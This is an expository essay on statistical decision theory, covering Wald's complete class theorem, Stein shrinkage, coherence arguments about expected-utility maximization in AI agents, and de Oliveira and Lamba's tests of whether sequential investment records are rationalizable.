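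Statisticians usually count losses instead of rewards. They call a policy a decision rule, and its expected loss under a given fact its *risk*. In *Statistical Decision Theory*, Rougier (2015) proves that whenever the agent's action does not affect the fact, she can find the rule with the lowest expected loss by choosing the best action for each observation separately, using the belief she would hold after seeing it.

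### Wald's complete class theorem

Abraham Wald's theorem connects these rules to dominance. In the form that Rougier gives for finite problems:

*If there are finitely many facts, observations and actions, a policy is admissible exactly when it is optimal under some prior that gives every fact a positive probability.*

A class of policies is "complete" if every policy outside it is dominated by one inside it. The finite theorem follows almost directly from the full-support version of the Wald–Pearce lemma. With finitely many observations and actions, there are finitely many unmixed policies, so we can treat each one as a single action with a payoff vector and apply the lemma to those actions.

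The theorem rules out most policies when the agent guesses from three independent sensor readings. There are eight possible series of readings and 256 unmixed policies. Each "red" reading multiplies the odds on red by 4 and each "blue" reading divides them by 4, so the best guess depends only on how many readings are red. Five policies are uniquely optimal under some prior: always guess red, never guess red, or guess red after at least one, two or three red readings. Guessing the majority colour is right 89.6% of the time, whichever colour is correct, and is optimal for p between 0.2 and 0.8. Another 12 policies are optimal only at certain priors, where both guesses are equally good after some of the series. The other 239 are dominated.

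The theorem takes the loss function and the sensor's accuracy as given and yields a prior, although the agent's choices cannot separate that prior from the scale of her rewards. *Complete Class* (abramdemski, 2018) suggests removing the assumption about accuracy by counting an observation error as part of the fact. There are then four possible facts, since the ball may be red or blue and the sensor right or wrong. Following the signal gives a reward of 1 whenever the sensor is right, and doing the opposite gives 1 whenever it is wrong. Neither policy dominates the other once the sensor is no longer assumed to be 80% accurate, and doing the opposite is optimal for an agent who thinks the sensor is usually wrong.

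Rougier warns that an admissible policy need not dominate an inadmissible one. For example, always guessing red is admissible and doing the opposite is not, but if the ball is blue, the first policy's reward is 0 and the second's is 0.2. A statistician who learns that her rule is inadmissible knows that a better rule exists, but may not know which. Rougier thinks it is reasonable for her to keep using her rule until she finds a better one.

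The theorem also depends on the list of actions being finite. Suppose an agent forecasts the probability f that a coin will land heads, and loses (1 − f)² if it does and f² if it doesn't. A forecast of exactly 0 is admissible, because every other forecast does worse if the coin lands tails. But an agent who gives heads any positive probability q does best by forecasting q, so no prior with full support makes 0 optimal. jessicata raised this example in a comment on *Complete Class*, and abramdemski revised the post in response. If the agent may forecast only whole percentages, 0 is optimal whenever q is at most half a percent, and the theorem holds again.

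### A prior that is not a probability distribution

Most estimation problems have infinitely many possible facts. Suppose an instrument gives a reading X equal to an unknown quantity θ plus a normally distributed error with mean 0 and variance 1, and the agent's loss is the squared difference between her estimate and θ. The usual estimate is X itself, which has a risk of 1 for every value of θ.

If her prior for θ is normal with mean 0 and variance A, her best estimate is A/(A + 1) times X, and its average risk is A/(A + 1). With A = 1 she halves the reading, for an average risk of 0.5, and with A = 99 she multiplies it by 0.99, for an average risk of 0.99. The usual estimate, X itself, has a risk of 1 and is never optimal under such a prior, though her best estimate approaches it as A grows. Hoff (2013), in *Bayes estimators*, observes that a shrunken estimate beats the usual one only where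 the statistician thinks θ is likely to be.

No prior of any other shape makes X the best estimate for every reading either. For any prior, the best estimate is X plus the slope, at X, of the logarithm of the predicted density of readings under that prior. For this to equal X everywhere, the slope would have to be zero everywhere, so the predicted density would be constant along the whole line and could not integrate to 1.

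Statisticians can still write down a flat "prior" that gives equal weight to every interval of the same length. Its total weight is infinite, so it is not a probability distribution, and they call it *improper*. If we use it in Bayes' rule anyway, the belief after the reading is a normal distribution centred on X, and the best estimate is X.

Yet the usual estimate is admissible, which can be proved by a method Colin Blyth published in 1951. If some rule dominated it, that rule would have to be better by at least a fixed amount over some interval of values of θ. A normal prior with a large variance A gives that interval a probability of roughly a constant divided by √A, so the rule's average risk would be below 1 by at least a similar amount. But under this prior, no rule can have an average risk more than 1/(A + 1) below 1. This is a contradiction, because 1/(A + 1) is much smaller than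 a constant divided by √A when A is large.

So an admissible policy need not be optimal under any genuine prior. Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser (2021), in *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals*, point out that Wald's result relies on strong compactness and continuity assumptions, and that there are counterexamples when either assumption is dropped.

### Ten quantities at once

Suppose the agent has ten such instruments, each measuring a different quantity with independent error, and her loss is the sum of the ten squared errors. The usual estimate is the ten readings unchanged, and its risk is 10. It is still optimal under a flat prior, but Charles Stein proved in 1956 that with d quantities it is admissible only if d is 1 or 2. Most statisticians had assumed otherwise, and Brown and Zhao (2012) report in *A Geometrical Explanation of Stein Shrinkage* that the statistician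 Erich Lehmann was "stunned with disbelief" when Stein told him.

Willard James and Stein published an explicit improvement in 1961. It multiplies every reading by the same factor,

1 − (d − 2)/‖X‖²,

where ‖X‖² is the sum of the squared readings. Its risk is

d − (d − 2)² E[1/‖X‖²],

which is below d for every possible set of true values. If all the true values are zero, the expectation of 1/‖X‖² is 1/(d − 2), and the risk is 2 for any d of at least 3. In ten dimensions the usual estimate therefore has a risk of 10 and the James–Stein estimate a risk of 2.

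The table compares both with halving every reading, which is optimal for an agent whose prior for each quantity is normal with mean 0 and variance 1.

| Each of the ten true values | Usual estimate | Halve every reading | James–Stein |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 10 | 5.0 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 10 | 25.0 | 9.3 |
| 10 | 10 | 252.5 | 9.9 |

Halving does badly when the prior is badly wrong. James–Stein avoids this because its factor depends on the data and approaches 1 when the readings are large. *Reversing the Stein Effect* (2012) emphasizes that it beats the usual estimate however far the true values lie from zero. When risk is averaged over the prior for which halving is optimal, James–Stein has a risk of 6, only slightly above 5 for halving, while the usual estimate has a risk of 10.

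### Why shrinking helps

Readings are on average too far from zero, because the errors add d to the expected value of ‖X‖². Brown and Zhao use plane geometry to explain why shrinking the readings helps. The ten true values can be treated as a single point, say at a distance of 3 from the origin. One component of the error lies along the line from the origin to that point, and the other nine are at right angles to it. The squares of those nine add up to 9 on average, so a typical reading lies 3 units along the line and 3 units off to the side. Its squared distance from the true point is 9. Halving the reading gives a point 1.5 units along and 1.5 to the side, whose squared distance from the true point is 2.25 + 2.25 = 4.5. Shrinking adds some error along the line but removes more of the sideways error.

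The component along the line also varies, which is why shrinking is not sure to help in two dimensions. Shrinking corrects this component when it is too large but makes it worse when it is too small, and the factor shrinks harder in the second case because the reading is shorter. Brown and Zhao replace d − 2 in the formula with a constant C, and find in a simplified calculation that shrinking is sure to help when C lies between 0 and 2(d − 2). No such C exists when d is 1 or 2, and for larger d the best choice is d − 2. They present this as an explanation, not a proof.

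The threshold at three dimensions also appears in Blyth's method. With d quantities, a wide normal prior with variance A gives a small region a probability of roughly a constant over A^(d/2), while the most any rule can gain on average over the usual estimate is d/(A + 1). In one dimension, the probability is much larger than the gain for large A, which produced the contradiction. In three or more dimensions, it is much smaller, so the argument does not rule out a better rule. In two dimensions, both fall at the same rate and the comparison is inconclusive, but Stein proved separately that the usual estimate is admissible.

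The ten quantities can be unrelated. The loss function connects them by letting a smaller error on one offset a larger error on another. Suppose the first true value is 4 and the rest are zero, the first reading is exactly 4, and the squares of the other nine readings add up to 9. Then ‖X‖² is 25 and the James–Stein factor is 1 − 8/25 = 0.68. The total squared error falls from 9 to 5.8, but the estimate of the first quantity moves from 4, which was right, to 2.72. An agent who cares only about the first quantity has a different loss function, under which the first reading is an admissible estimate, and she has no reason to let the other nine change it.

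### Dominance without a margin

In a finite problem, the Wald–Pearce lemma implies that a strictly dominated policy does worse than the policy that dominates it by at least a fixed margin, whatever the fact. The usual estimate is also strictly dominated, but the margin shrinks towards zero as the true values move away from the origin. Its worst-case risk of 10 is the lowest any estimate can achieve, so an estimate can minimize worst-case risk and still be inadmissible, as the blog post *Stein’s Paradox* explains.

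The James–Stein estimate is itself inadmissible. If the squares of the ten readings add up to only 4, it multiplies each reading by 1 − 8/4 = −1, reversing its sign. *Some notes on improving upon the James-Stein estimator* describes the standard correction, which replaces a negative factor with zero and dominates the original. Maruyama and Takemura (2025) construct a general class of estimates that dominate the James–Stein estimate in *A new perspective on dominating the James–Stein estimator*.

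Allowing improper priors restores one direction of the link between admissibility and optimality. *From Minimax Shrinkage Estimation to Minimax Shrinkage Prediction* (2012) recounts Lawrence Brown's 1971 proof that, for a normal mean with squared-error loss, the rules that are optimal under some prior, proper or improper, form a complete class. This class therefore includes every admissible estimate, but it also includes the usual estimate in ten dimensions, which is inadmissible.

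Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser close the gap by allowing priors with *infinitesimal* probabilities, which are positive but smaller than every positive real number. A policy is admissible exactly when it does at least as well as every ordinary policy under some prior that gives each fact a positive probability, possibly an infinitesimal one. In the coin forecast, if heads has an infinitesimal probability ε, the ideal forecast would be ε. Ordinary forecasts are real numbers, and 0 is the real number closest to ε, so a forecast of 0 is optimal among ordinary forecasts even though heads has a positive probability.

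For problems with bounded risk and some further regularity, Duanmu and colleagues show that priors can instead be *finitely additive*, so that infinitely many facts may each have probability zero and together have probability 1. Such beliefs create their own dominance problem. *Dominating Countably Many Forecasts* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2014) discusses an example from Bruno de Finetti. In a simple version, someone draws a positive whole number, and an agent gives each number probability zero. She considers zero a fair price for a ticket that pays 1 if a particular number comes up, so she is willing to give such tickets away. If she gives away one for every number, she is certain to lose 1. She still meets de Finetti's standard of coherence, which requires only that no finite set of tickets guarantee her a loss.

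### Must an undominated agent maximize expected utility?

Some writers on AI safety have drawn a much broader conclusion from theorems like Wald's. They argue that a capable agent will not follow dominated policies, and that an agent that avoids them must act as if it were maximizing expected utility. If so, we could predict a lot about advanced AI systems without knowing how they were built.

One reason to rest this on the complete class theorem is that it concerns the decision the agent actually faces. Other arguments involve an exploiter who offers the agent a "Dutch book", a set of bets that guarantees a loss, or a "money pump", a series of trades that leaves it with less than it started with. An agent could reply that nobody is offering it those bets or trades. In *Complete Class*, the critic instead helps the agent by pointing out a mixture that does better whatever the fact, like the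 friend who advised a coin toss between the two bets. The post also sketches how to weaken the assumptions, for example by deriving numerical rewards under each fact from the agent's preferences among lotteries.

jessicata objected that the theorem shows only that some prior would rationalize an admissible policy, and not that the agent arrived at the policy by using one. abramdemski largely agreed. Someone who follows the sensor out of habit behaves exactly like an agent with a prior between 0.2 and 0.8, but we can't infer from this what she will do when the sensor changes.

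Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, disputed an earlier step in the argument. The complete class theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are *complete*, meaning that for any two options, it either prefers one or is indifferent between them. But an agent might do neither, as in Thornley's example of a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If the agent were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg. If it still has no preference after the dollar is added, it has a *preferential gap*, and no utility function can represent its preferences.

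In the standard money pump against such an agent, the agent starts with the egg and swaps it for the album, since it does not prefer the egg. It then swaps the album for the egg minus a dollar, since it does not prefer the album to that either, and ends up worse off than it started. Thornley replies that the agent need not make the second trade. It can follow a policy of never choosing an option that it likes less than one it has already turned down. If its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the trades, this policy protects it from every such pump and never requires it to act against a preference.

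The reply works against this pump, but a coin toss makes the agent's position harder to defend. Suppose the agent cares about money and sentiment and has no exchange rate between them. In invented values for (money, sentiment), the egg is worth (10, 0), the egg plus a dollar (11, 0) and the album (0, 10). If a coin lands heads, the agent will choose between the egg plus a dollar and the album, and if it lands tails, between the egg alone and the album. Taking the album on heads and the egg on tails violates no preference at the time, and Thornley's policy permits it. The expected result is (5, 5). Taking the egg plus a dollar on heads and the album on tails gives (5.5, 5), which is better for money and no worse for sentiment.

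An agent that compares whole plans in advance would avoid this mistake. Wald's reasoning then applies, with money and sentiment in place of the two facts. If no mixture of plans weakly dominates a plan, that plan maximizes some weighted sum of money and sentiment. So within a single problem that it can survey in advance, an agent with incomplete preferences acts as if it had a rate of exchange between them. The theorem allows the agent to use a different rate in the next problem, whereas expected utility maximization in the broader sense requires the same rate throughout.

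The replies to Thornley were partly about wording. A commenter under *there are no coherence theorems* objected that every theorem has assumptions, and that an informal summary need not list them all. The commenter offered their own small theorem, which says that an agent's preferences have no cycles if it states a price for every switch between two worlds and can't be money-pumped. They acknowledged that stating all those prices already assumes completeness. Thornley agreed that this is a theorem but replied that it rules out only cycles, and does not show that the agent maximizes expected utility. By the end they agreed on the mathematics. The commenter also thought the case for AI risk needs a separate argument that AI systems will have goals at all. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, had earlier defended the link between coherence and goals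 against similar doubts from Rohin Shah.

*Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers*, a post from April 2026, criticizes the complete class theorem for assuming a utility function at the outset, and replaces dominance with two other conditions. First, the agent's choice must depend only on the list of lotteries available to it. Second, if the agent has to appoint a successor to face one of several possible situations, it must appoint one whose choices lead to the same results as its own would, whenever such a candidate is available. The post proves that an agent meets both conditions if and only if it maximizes expected utility. The proof again uses a separating plane, but the plane's slope now gives the utilities of outcomes instead of the probabilities of facts.

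The agent with the egg and the album can fail the second condition. If it would take the album on heads and the plain egg on tails, it would prefer to appoint a successor who takes the improved egg on heads and the album on tails. Thornley's policy breaks the first condition because it makes the agent's choice between the album and the egg minus a dollar depend on whether the agent has already turned down the egg. Someone who accepts that policy as reasonable will reject the theorem's first premise. The dispute is about whether an agent may consider its past options when making its present choice.

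## Investing in stages while information arrives

In the estimation problems, all the data arrived before the agent made its only choice. But a firm developing a product usually has to spend some money, learn a little, and then decide whether to spend more. Someone examining the firm's record later can see what it did but not what it knew at each point. De Oliveira and Lamba ask which records a rational agent could have produced.

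In the model, the agent sees a signal and then takes an action in each of a fixed number of periods. At the end it receives a reward u(a, f), which depends on the whole action sequence a and the fact f. An observer knows the reward function and sees the actions, but does not know the agent's prior or how its signals relate to the fact. An action sequence is *rationalizable* if an optimizing agent would take it with positive probability under some prior and some flow of information.

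### Good news followed by bad news

A chief executive can fund a project in two rounds, each costing 1. If she funds both and market conditions turn out good, the project returns 4. If conditions are bad, it returns nothing. She can also stop after the first round and lose the 1 she spent.

| Action sequence | Good conditions | Bad conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Don't invest | 0 | 0 |
| Invest, then pull back | −1 | −1 |
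| Invest in both rounds | 2 | −2 |

Investing and then pulling back is worse than not investing, whatever the market does. De Oliveira and Lamba call such a sequence of actions *apparently dominated*, meaning that another sequence, or a lottery over sequences, does better whatever the facts are. A shareholder might take this sequence as proof of incompetence.

But suppose the executive thinks good and bad conditions are equally likely, and knows she will get a reliable market study after the first round. If she invests, she will continue and earn 2 half the time, and pull back and lose 1 the other half, for an average gain of 0.5. So she should invest. If the study then shows that conditions are bad, she should pull back, because continuing would double her loss.

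The explanation depends on when the study arrives. If she had it before the first round, she would either complete the project or never start it. If she planned from the start to invest and then pull back regardless of what she learned, she would certainly lose 1, so no belief could make that plan optimal. De Oliveira and Lamba note in their 2019 draft that this action sequence is rationalizable with positive probability but never with probability 1.

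Suppose she always invests in the first round and then pulls back with probability γ. She loses 1 when she pulls back and earns at most 2 when she continues, so her expected reward is at most 2(1 − γ) − γ = 2 − 3γ. Not investing would give her 0, so investing can be optimal only if γ is at most 2/3. If she only sometimes invests, the same limit applies to the probability that she pulls back after investing.

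She reaches this limit if her prior probability of good conditions is 1/3 and the study is perfectly reliable. She then continues a third of the time and pulls back otherwise, for an expected reward of 0. De Oliveira and Lamba get the same figure from an even prior and a less reliable study, which is always correct when conditions are bad but only two thirds of the time when they are good.

They also apply the method to a worker who finishes a job that she would not have started if she had known how long it would take. This is a two-period version of a model by Ely and Szydlowski. Each round of effort costs her 2, and finishing the job pays 3. An easy job takes one round and a hard job takes two. Working both rounds loses 1 in either case, so it is apparently dominated by never starting. But if she works one round and learns that the job is hard, a second round costs 2 and earns her 3, so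 she continues. She will start only if her gains of 1 on easy jobs make up for her losses of 1 on hard ones, so she can work both rounds at most half the time. If effort costs c per round and the payment is R, with R between c and 2c, this limit is (R − c)/c.

### Waiting before placing a bet

A firm must bet on one of two technologies, X or Y, without knowing which will succeed. The right bet pays 5 and the wrong one pays 3. The firm can also wait one period before betting, but this multiplies its payoff by a discount factor δ between 0 and 1.

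| Fact | Bet on X now | Bet on Y now | Wait, then bet on X | Wait, then bet on Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X succeeds | 5 | 3 | 5δ | 3δ |
| Y succeeds | 3 | 5 | 3δ | 5δ |

Making a bet immediately always pays more than waiting to make the same bet. But the firm may not know yet which bet it would make later, so neither way of waiting is necessarily dominated.

If δ is below 3/5, waiting pays less than 3 even when the later bet is right, so either immediate bet is better. In fact, waiting can't be optimal if δ is below 4/5, whatever the firm believes or expects to learn. Waiting never pays more than 5δ, which is then less than 4, and the firm can get 4 on average, whichever technology succeeds, by tossing a coin now to choose between X and Y.

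When δ is at least 4/5, waiting is rationalizable. Suppose the firm has an even prior and expects to find out which technology will succeed before the second period. Waiting is then worth 5δ, which is at least 4, and an immediate bet is worth 4. An observer who sees a firm wait can conclude that δ is at least 4/5 without knowing what information the firm has.

If many firms face this decision, the observer can learn more from the share that wait and then choose X. De Oliveira and Lamba show that this share can be at most 3 − 2/δ. The firms can reach this limit if they initially consider X and Y equally likely to succeed and later see a report that always favours X when X will succeed, and favours X with probability α when Y will succeed. A firm that follows the report gets δ(5 − α) on average, so waiting is worthwhile only if α is at most 5 − 4/δ. The report favours X with probability (1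 + α)/2, which is therefore at most 3 − 2/δ.

If δ is 0.9, α can be as high as 5/9, and up to about 78% of firms can wait and then choose X. This maximum share is 50% when δ is 0.8 and about 89% when δ is 0.95. Firms that choose X more often than X succeeds must sometimes be wrong, and these mistakes offset the value of waiting for information.

The limit 3 − 2/δ applies only to the share of firms that wait and then bet on one particular technology, although de Oliveira and Lamba describe it in their introduction as a limit on the share of firms that wait. With an even prior and a perfectly reliable report, every firm can wait once δ reaches 4/5, and half of them then bet on each technology.

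The limit also gives the observer a tighter estimate of δ. If 90% of firms wait and then choose X, δ must be at least 2/(3 − 0.9), or about 0.95.

### Advice that an agent can follow in time

The coin toss rules out waiting because the firm can use it when it has to decide. "Make the bet now that you would make later" sounds better, but the firm can't follow that rule because it doesn't yet know which bet it would make later. Similarly, the executive can't stay out of exactly the projects she will later pull back from, because she doesn't yet know which ones they are.

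A *deviation rule* D replaces each action sequence b with a lottery D(b) over action sequences. It must be *adapted*, which means that the probabilities of the first t replacement actions depend only on the first t actions of b. For example, if two sequences begin with the same action, the rule must give the same probabilities for the first replacement action. The agent can then follow the rule one period at a time, by working out what she would have done so far under her original policy and taking the replacement action.

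An action sequence a is *truly dominated* if some deviation rule D satisfies two conditions:

1. u(D(a), f) > u(a, f) for every fact f.
2. u(D(b), f) ≥ u(b, f) for every action sequence b and every fact f.

The rule must improve on the sequence a whatever the fact is, and it must not make any other sequence worse. In the waiting example, the rule "toss a coin instead of waiting, and otherwise change nothing" meets both conditions when δ is below 4/5.

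No rule meets these conditions for investing and then pulling back. Investing in both rounds yields 2 in good conditions, more than any other sequence, so condition 2 requires the rule to leave that sequence unchanged. The rule must therefore keep the first investment, and because it is adapted, it must do so even when the executive would have pulled back later. The only alternative to pulling back is then to continue investing, which is worse in bad conditions.

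Sometimes an improving rule must use the agent's later actions too. In an example with invented numbers, a firm leases an old machine or a new one, receives news about demand, and then makes cups or plates. The new machine always pays 1 more than the old one.

| Action sequence | Cups in demand | Plates in demand |
|---|---|---|
| Old machine, cups | 3 | 0 |
| Old machine, plates | 0 | 3 |
| New machine, cups | 4 | 1 |
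| New machine, plates | 1 | 4 |

The firm can follow the advice "lease the new machine, then make whatever you would have made", because it chooses the product after the news arrives. This rule dominates both sequences that use the old machine. A rule that fixed the odds of making each product in advance would not work, because it would have to pay at least 3 whichever product was in demand, and the new machine's two payoffs add up to only 5.

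Suppose we change one number, so that the old machine also pays 4 for cups when cups are in demand. The firm can then justify leasing the old machine or making plates, but never the two together. It would lease the old machine only if it were certain of demand for cups, and then no later news could give it a reason to make plates. The same deviation rule shows this, since it improves on "old machine, plates" for both kinds of demand and makes nothing else worse. De Oliveira and Lamba use a similar example to show that Roger Myerson's older test, which examines one period at a time, can fail to rule out sequences that no rational agent would take.

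### Theorem 1

De Oliveira and Lamba's main result is:

*An action sequence is not rationalizable exactly when it is truly dominated.*

If there is only one period, every deviation rule is adapted and the theorem reduces to the Wald–Pearce lemma. The lemma also shows that any sequence that is not apparently dominated is rationalizable. If we treat each sequence as a single action, the lemma gives a belief that makes the sequence optimal, and it is then optimal for an agent who starts with this belief and learns nothing. The longer test is therefore needed only for apparently dominated sequences.

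To prove one direction, suppose D dominates a, and an agent has a policy that produces a with positive probability. Because D is adapted, she could instead follow that policy and apply D to each action as she goes. She would then do better whenever the original policy would have produced a, and no worse otherwise. The original policy was therefore not optimal, whatever her prior and information.

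To prove the other direction, we have to derive a single deviation rule from the fact that no suitable prior and information exist. The first step is a simplification called the *obedience principle*, which lets us replace signals of any kind with recommendations. Suppose a policy is optimal under some prior and flow of information. In each period, the agent now hears only the action that this policy would have chosen. She has no reason to disobey. Any way of responding to the recommendations is a deviation rule that she could have applied to her policy when she had the original signals, so if disobeying helped her now, her original policy would not have been optimal.

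Everything we need to know about the prior and the information is now in one table γ, where γ(b, f) is the probability that the fact is f and the agent hears the recommendations in b. Any table of probabilities is possible, since the observer may suppose any prior and any information. The expected gain from using a deviation rule D instead of obeying is

G(γ, D) = Σ γ(b, f) [u(D(b), f) − u(b, f)],

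where the sum runs over all action sequences and facts. If a is not rationalizable, then for every table that gives a positive probability there is a rule with a positive gain. We need one rule that has a positive gain for all of these tables.

The proof of the Wald–Pearce lemma used von Neumann's minimax theorem to exchange the two choices, but that theorem does not apply directly here. The tables in question must assign positive probability to *a*, and this probability can be arbitrarily close to zero, so the best available gain may be too. De Oliveira and Lamba prove a replacement, the *polyhedral switching lemma*. It allows the exchange when one set consists of the solutions to finitely many linear inequalities, strict or not, the other consists of all mixtures of finitely many points, and the gain is linear in each choice.

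The proof of the lemma starts from finitely many deviation rules, from which we can make all the others by mixing. If a is not rationalizable, no table can assign positive probability to a while leaving every one of these rules without a gain. These conditions form a system of linear inequalities with no solution. By a theorem that Theodore Motzkin published in 1936, we can multiply the inequalities in any such system by nonnegative weights and add them to get a contradiction. The weights on the deviation rules, rescaled to add up to 1, give a mixture D* with a positive gain for every table that assigns positive probability to a.

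We now check that D* meets the two conditions. If the table puts all its probability on a and a single fact f, the positive gain means that D* improves on a for that fact. For any other sequence b, we can put almost all the probability on b and f and a tiny probability ε on a. The total gain stays positive as ε shrinks to zero, so the gain on b can't be negative, which proves the theorem.

A single rationalizable record is only weak evidence that an agent revises her beliefs correctly. De Oliveira and Lamba credit Andrew Caplin with pointing out that agents who violate Bayes' rule could produce the same set of sequences, as long as they agree with a Bayesian about which facts are impossible.

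### A linear program for true dominance

To test a sequence a, we can look for the deviation rule with the largest guaranteed improvement. Let D(c|b) be the probability that the rule replaces sequence b with sequence c. De Oliveira and Lamba choose these probabilities and a number k to maximize k, subject to four constraints:

- The probabilities D(c|b) are nonnegative and add up to 1 for each b.
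- For any two sequences that share their first t actions, D gives the same probabilities to each series of t replacement actions.
- Σ D(c|b) [u(c, f) − u(b, f)] ≥ 0 for every sequence b and every fact f, where the sum runs over c.
- Σ D(c|a) [u(c, f) − u(a, f)] ≥ k for every fact f, where the sum again runs over c.

All of these are linear, so standard software can solve the problem. A rule that changes nothing has k = 0, so the optimal k is never negative. If it is positive, a is dominated, and the solution includes a rule that dominates a.

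Suppose δ is 0.7 in the waiting example, and we want to test "wait, then bet on X". The fair coin toss guarantees an improvement of only 0.5, because it pays 4 when X succeeds and waiting pays 3.5. The program finds a better rule, which bets immediately on X with probability 3/4 and on Y with probability 1/4. This pays 4.5 if X succeeds and 3.5 if Y does, compared with 3.5 and 2.1 for waiting and then betting on X, so the guaranteed improvement is 1. A higher probability of X would violate the third constraint, because a firm that would have waited and then correctly chosen Y would get less than 3.5. If δ is 0.85, the largest possible k is 0.

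Often the search needs to cover only some of the rules. In the investment example, there are 27 ways to replace each of the three sequences with one of the same three, and 15 of these are adapted. De Oliveira and Lamba report that only three rules matter. For problems where the agent chooses in each of T periods whether to stop or continue, they can reduce the number of relevant rules to exactly T, when it might otherwise grow exponentially with T.

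As de Oliveira and Lamba observe in their 2019 draft, a single rule can also dominate every truly dominated sequence at once. We can build it by finding a rule for each such sequence and choosing among these rules at random. This works because each rule improves its own sequence without making any other sequence worse.

### Records of many agents

An observer with records from many agents can ask whether the whole distribution of their behaviour is rationalizable. If he also learns the fact in each case, he can construct the table γ from the data. By Theorem 2, the distribution is not rationalizable exactly when some deviation rule D has a positive average gain, G(γ, D) > 0. This follows from the obedience principle without any exchange of choices, because the data fix the table.

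Suppose half the executives in the investment example pull back and half continue. Of those who continue, half face good conditions and half face bad ones. Their gains and losses cancel out, while those who pull back lose 1 each, so the average reward is −0.5. The executives would have done better on average by not investing, so the observer can reject the hypothesis that their choices were optimal.

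If he sees only their actions, he can't reject it, because those who continued might all have faced good conditions. In this case he has to use Theorem 3. Let γ(b) be the share of agents who take sequence b. The distribution is not rationalizable exactly when some deviation rule D satisfies

Σ γ(b) min [u(D(b), f) − u(b, f)] > 0,

where the minimum is over facts f and the sum is over sequences b. For each sequence, the observer assumes the fact that is least favourable to the rule, and then averages over sequences. De Oliveira and Lamba use linear programs for both theorems too.

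Applying Theorem 3 to the rule "never invest" gives the earlier limit of 2/3. The rule gains 1 for each executive who pulled back and, in the worst case, loses 2 for each who continued. The total is positive if more than twice as many pull back as continue. Any distribution in which at most twice as many pull back as continue is rationalizable, because we can build it from groups in which nobody invests, everyone continues, or two thirds pull back.

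For the waiting example with δ = 0.9, a suitable rule replaces waiting with an immediate bet on X 95% of the time and on Y 5% of the time. A firm that would have waited and then chosen X gains 0.4 whichever technology succeeds. One that would have waited and then chosen Y loses at most 1.4. The average gain is positive if more than 1.4/1.8, or 78%, of the waiting firms would have chosen X, which matches the limit we found from the opposite direction.

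These tests assume that all agents have the same rewards and prior, and that their signals are independent. The agents can have different kinds of information, because if groups learn in different ways, each group's distribution is rationalizable, and so is the average of these distributions.

The limits can fail when the agents' signals are not independent. Suppose every executive faces the same market and hears the same public news, which is good before the first round and bad afterwards. All of them may then invest and pull back, although the limit on the share who do so is 2/3. The observer has in effect seen one history many times. He can still use Theorem 1 to check whether each sequence could occur, because it needs no assumption about how the agents' signals are related.

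Knowing the prior can make the limit much lower. Suppose the executives start out 90% sure of good conditions, and this confidence is justified. They pull back only when the probability of good conditions has fallen to 1/4 or less, so at least three quarters of those who pull back must face bad conditions. Only 10% of all executives face bad conditions, so at most about 13% can pull back. De Oliveira and Lamba treat the general problem with a fixed prior in a companion paper.

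### The effect of risk aversion

If the payoffs in the waiting example are sums of money, a risk-averse firm values an even chance of 3 or 5 at less than 4, so the coin toss is a weaker argument against waiting.

If a firm's utility is the logarithm of its payoff, the coin toss is worth the same as a sure payment of √15, or about 3.87. Waiting is then rationalizable if 5δ is at least that much, so the threshold for δ falls from 0.8 to about 0.775. If the firm instead likes risk, with utility equal to the square of its payoff, the coin toss is worth a sure payment of about 4.12 and the threshold rises to about 0.825. No amount of risk aversion can justify waiting when δ is below 3/5, because even the wrong immediate bet then pays more than the right bet made later.

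De Oliveira and Lamba prove in general that if an action sequence is not rationalizable for one agent, it is not rationalizable for any less risk-averse agent. A deviation rule that dominates the sequence for the first agent also dominates it for the second, for the same reason that a mixture that dominates a single action still dominates it when the agent becomes less risk-averse.

The statement concerns only rationalizable sequences, but its proof uses deviation rules throughout. De Oliveira and Lamba say they know of no proof that works directly with the agent's possible information.

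### When actions change what the agent learns

All these results assume that the agent's actions do not affect her signals. This is reasonable for a firm that waits for a public report, but an executive may have to enter a market to learn about it. *Information design in multistage games* (Makris and Renou, 2023) extends Theorem 1 to agents whose signals can depend on their past actions.

One of their examples has the same structure as a bet on the colour of a ball. In each of two periods, an agent bets on red, bets on blue or passes. A correct bet pays 1, a wrong bet or a pass pays nothing, and she receives her total reward at the end. If her information does not depend on what she does, passing in the first period and then betting on red is truly dominated. She could instead choose her first bet by tossing a coin and leave her second action unchanged, which would gain her 0.5 on average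 whatever the ball's colour.

Now suppose that passing reveals the colour and betting reveals nothing. If she passes, she is sure to win the second bet, for a total of 1. With an even prior, betting twice without information is also worth 1, so the two options tie and passing first is rationalizable. With any other prior it is not, because betting twice on the likelier colour is worth more than 1. If the second bet pays 2 instead of 1 and the prior is even, passing is strictly better, since it is worth 2 and betting blindly is worth 1.5. The coin toss still dominates passing if her information is fixed.

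The advice fails because it assumes the agent will still hear the same news after she changes her first action. Makris and Renou therefore call a sequence *surely dominated* if some deviation rule improves on it for every fact, whatever recommendations the agent hears after she first disobeys, and makes no other sequence worse under the same conditions. They prove that a sequence is rationalizable exactly when it is not surely dominated. Every surely dominated sequence is truly dominated, so letting information depend on actions can only add to the set of rationalizable sequences.

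In the waiting example, a firm that bets immediately has no later decision to make, so it loses nothing by missing later news. The coin toss still rules out waiting when δ is below 4/5. In their 2025 paper, de Oliveira and Lamba regarded the corresponding extensions of Theorems 2 and 3 as open questions.

Makris and Renou also consider facts that change over time in response to the agent's actions, but they do not let the added signals change the facts. One of their examples, restated here with a machine, shows how this difference could go unnoticed. Suppose the machine breaks down half the time on its low setting and five sixths of the time on its high setting, and the operator earns 1 if it keeps running. Whether it breaks down is not determined before she chooses a setting, so no advance information can help her. Her best choice is the low setting, which earns her 0.5 on average.

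Now suppose she sees one of two equally likely lights before choosing. After a green light, the machine always runs on low and always breaks down on high. After a red light, it always breaks down on low and breaks down two thirds of the time on high. Averaged over the two lights, each setting has the same breakdown rate as before. But if she chooses low after green and high after red, she earns 2/3 on average. The lights can raise her reward in this way only if they help determine whether the machine breaks down.

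## Planning when the reward is unknown and nothing is learned about it

The executive in the last case knew what she wanted and received news about the market. Now suppose a robot will move around a building for months. Its programmer knows where each action takes it but not what its owner wants, and the robot will learn nothing about that while it works. The unknown fact here is the reward function. The robot's policy can respond to its location, but the robot will get no news about the reward to respond to.

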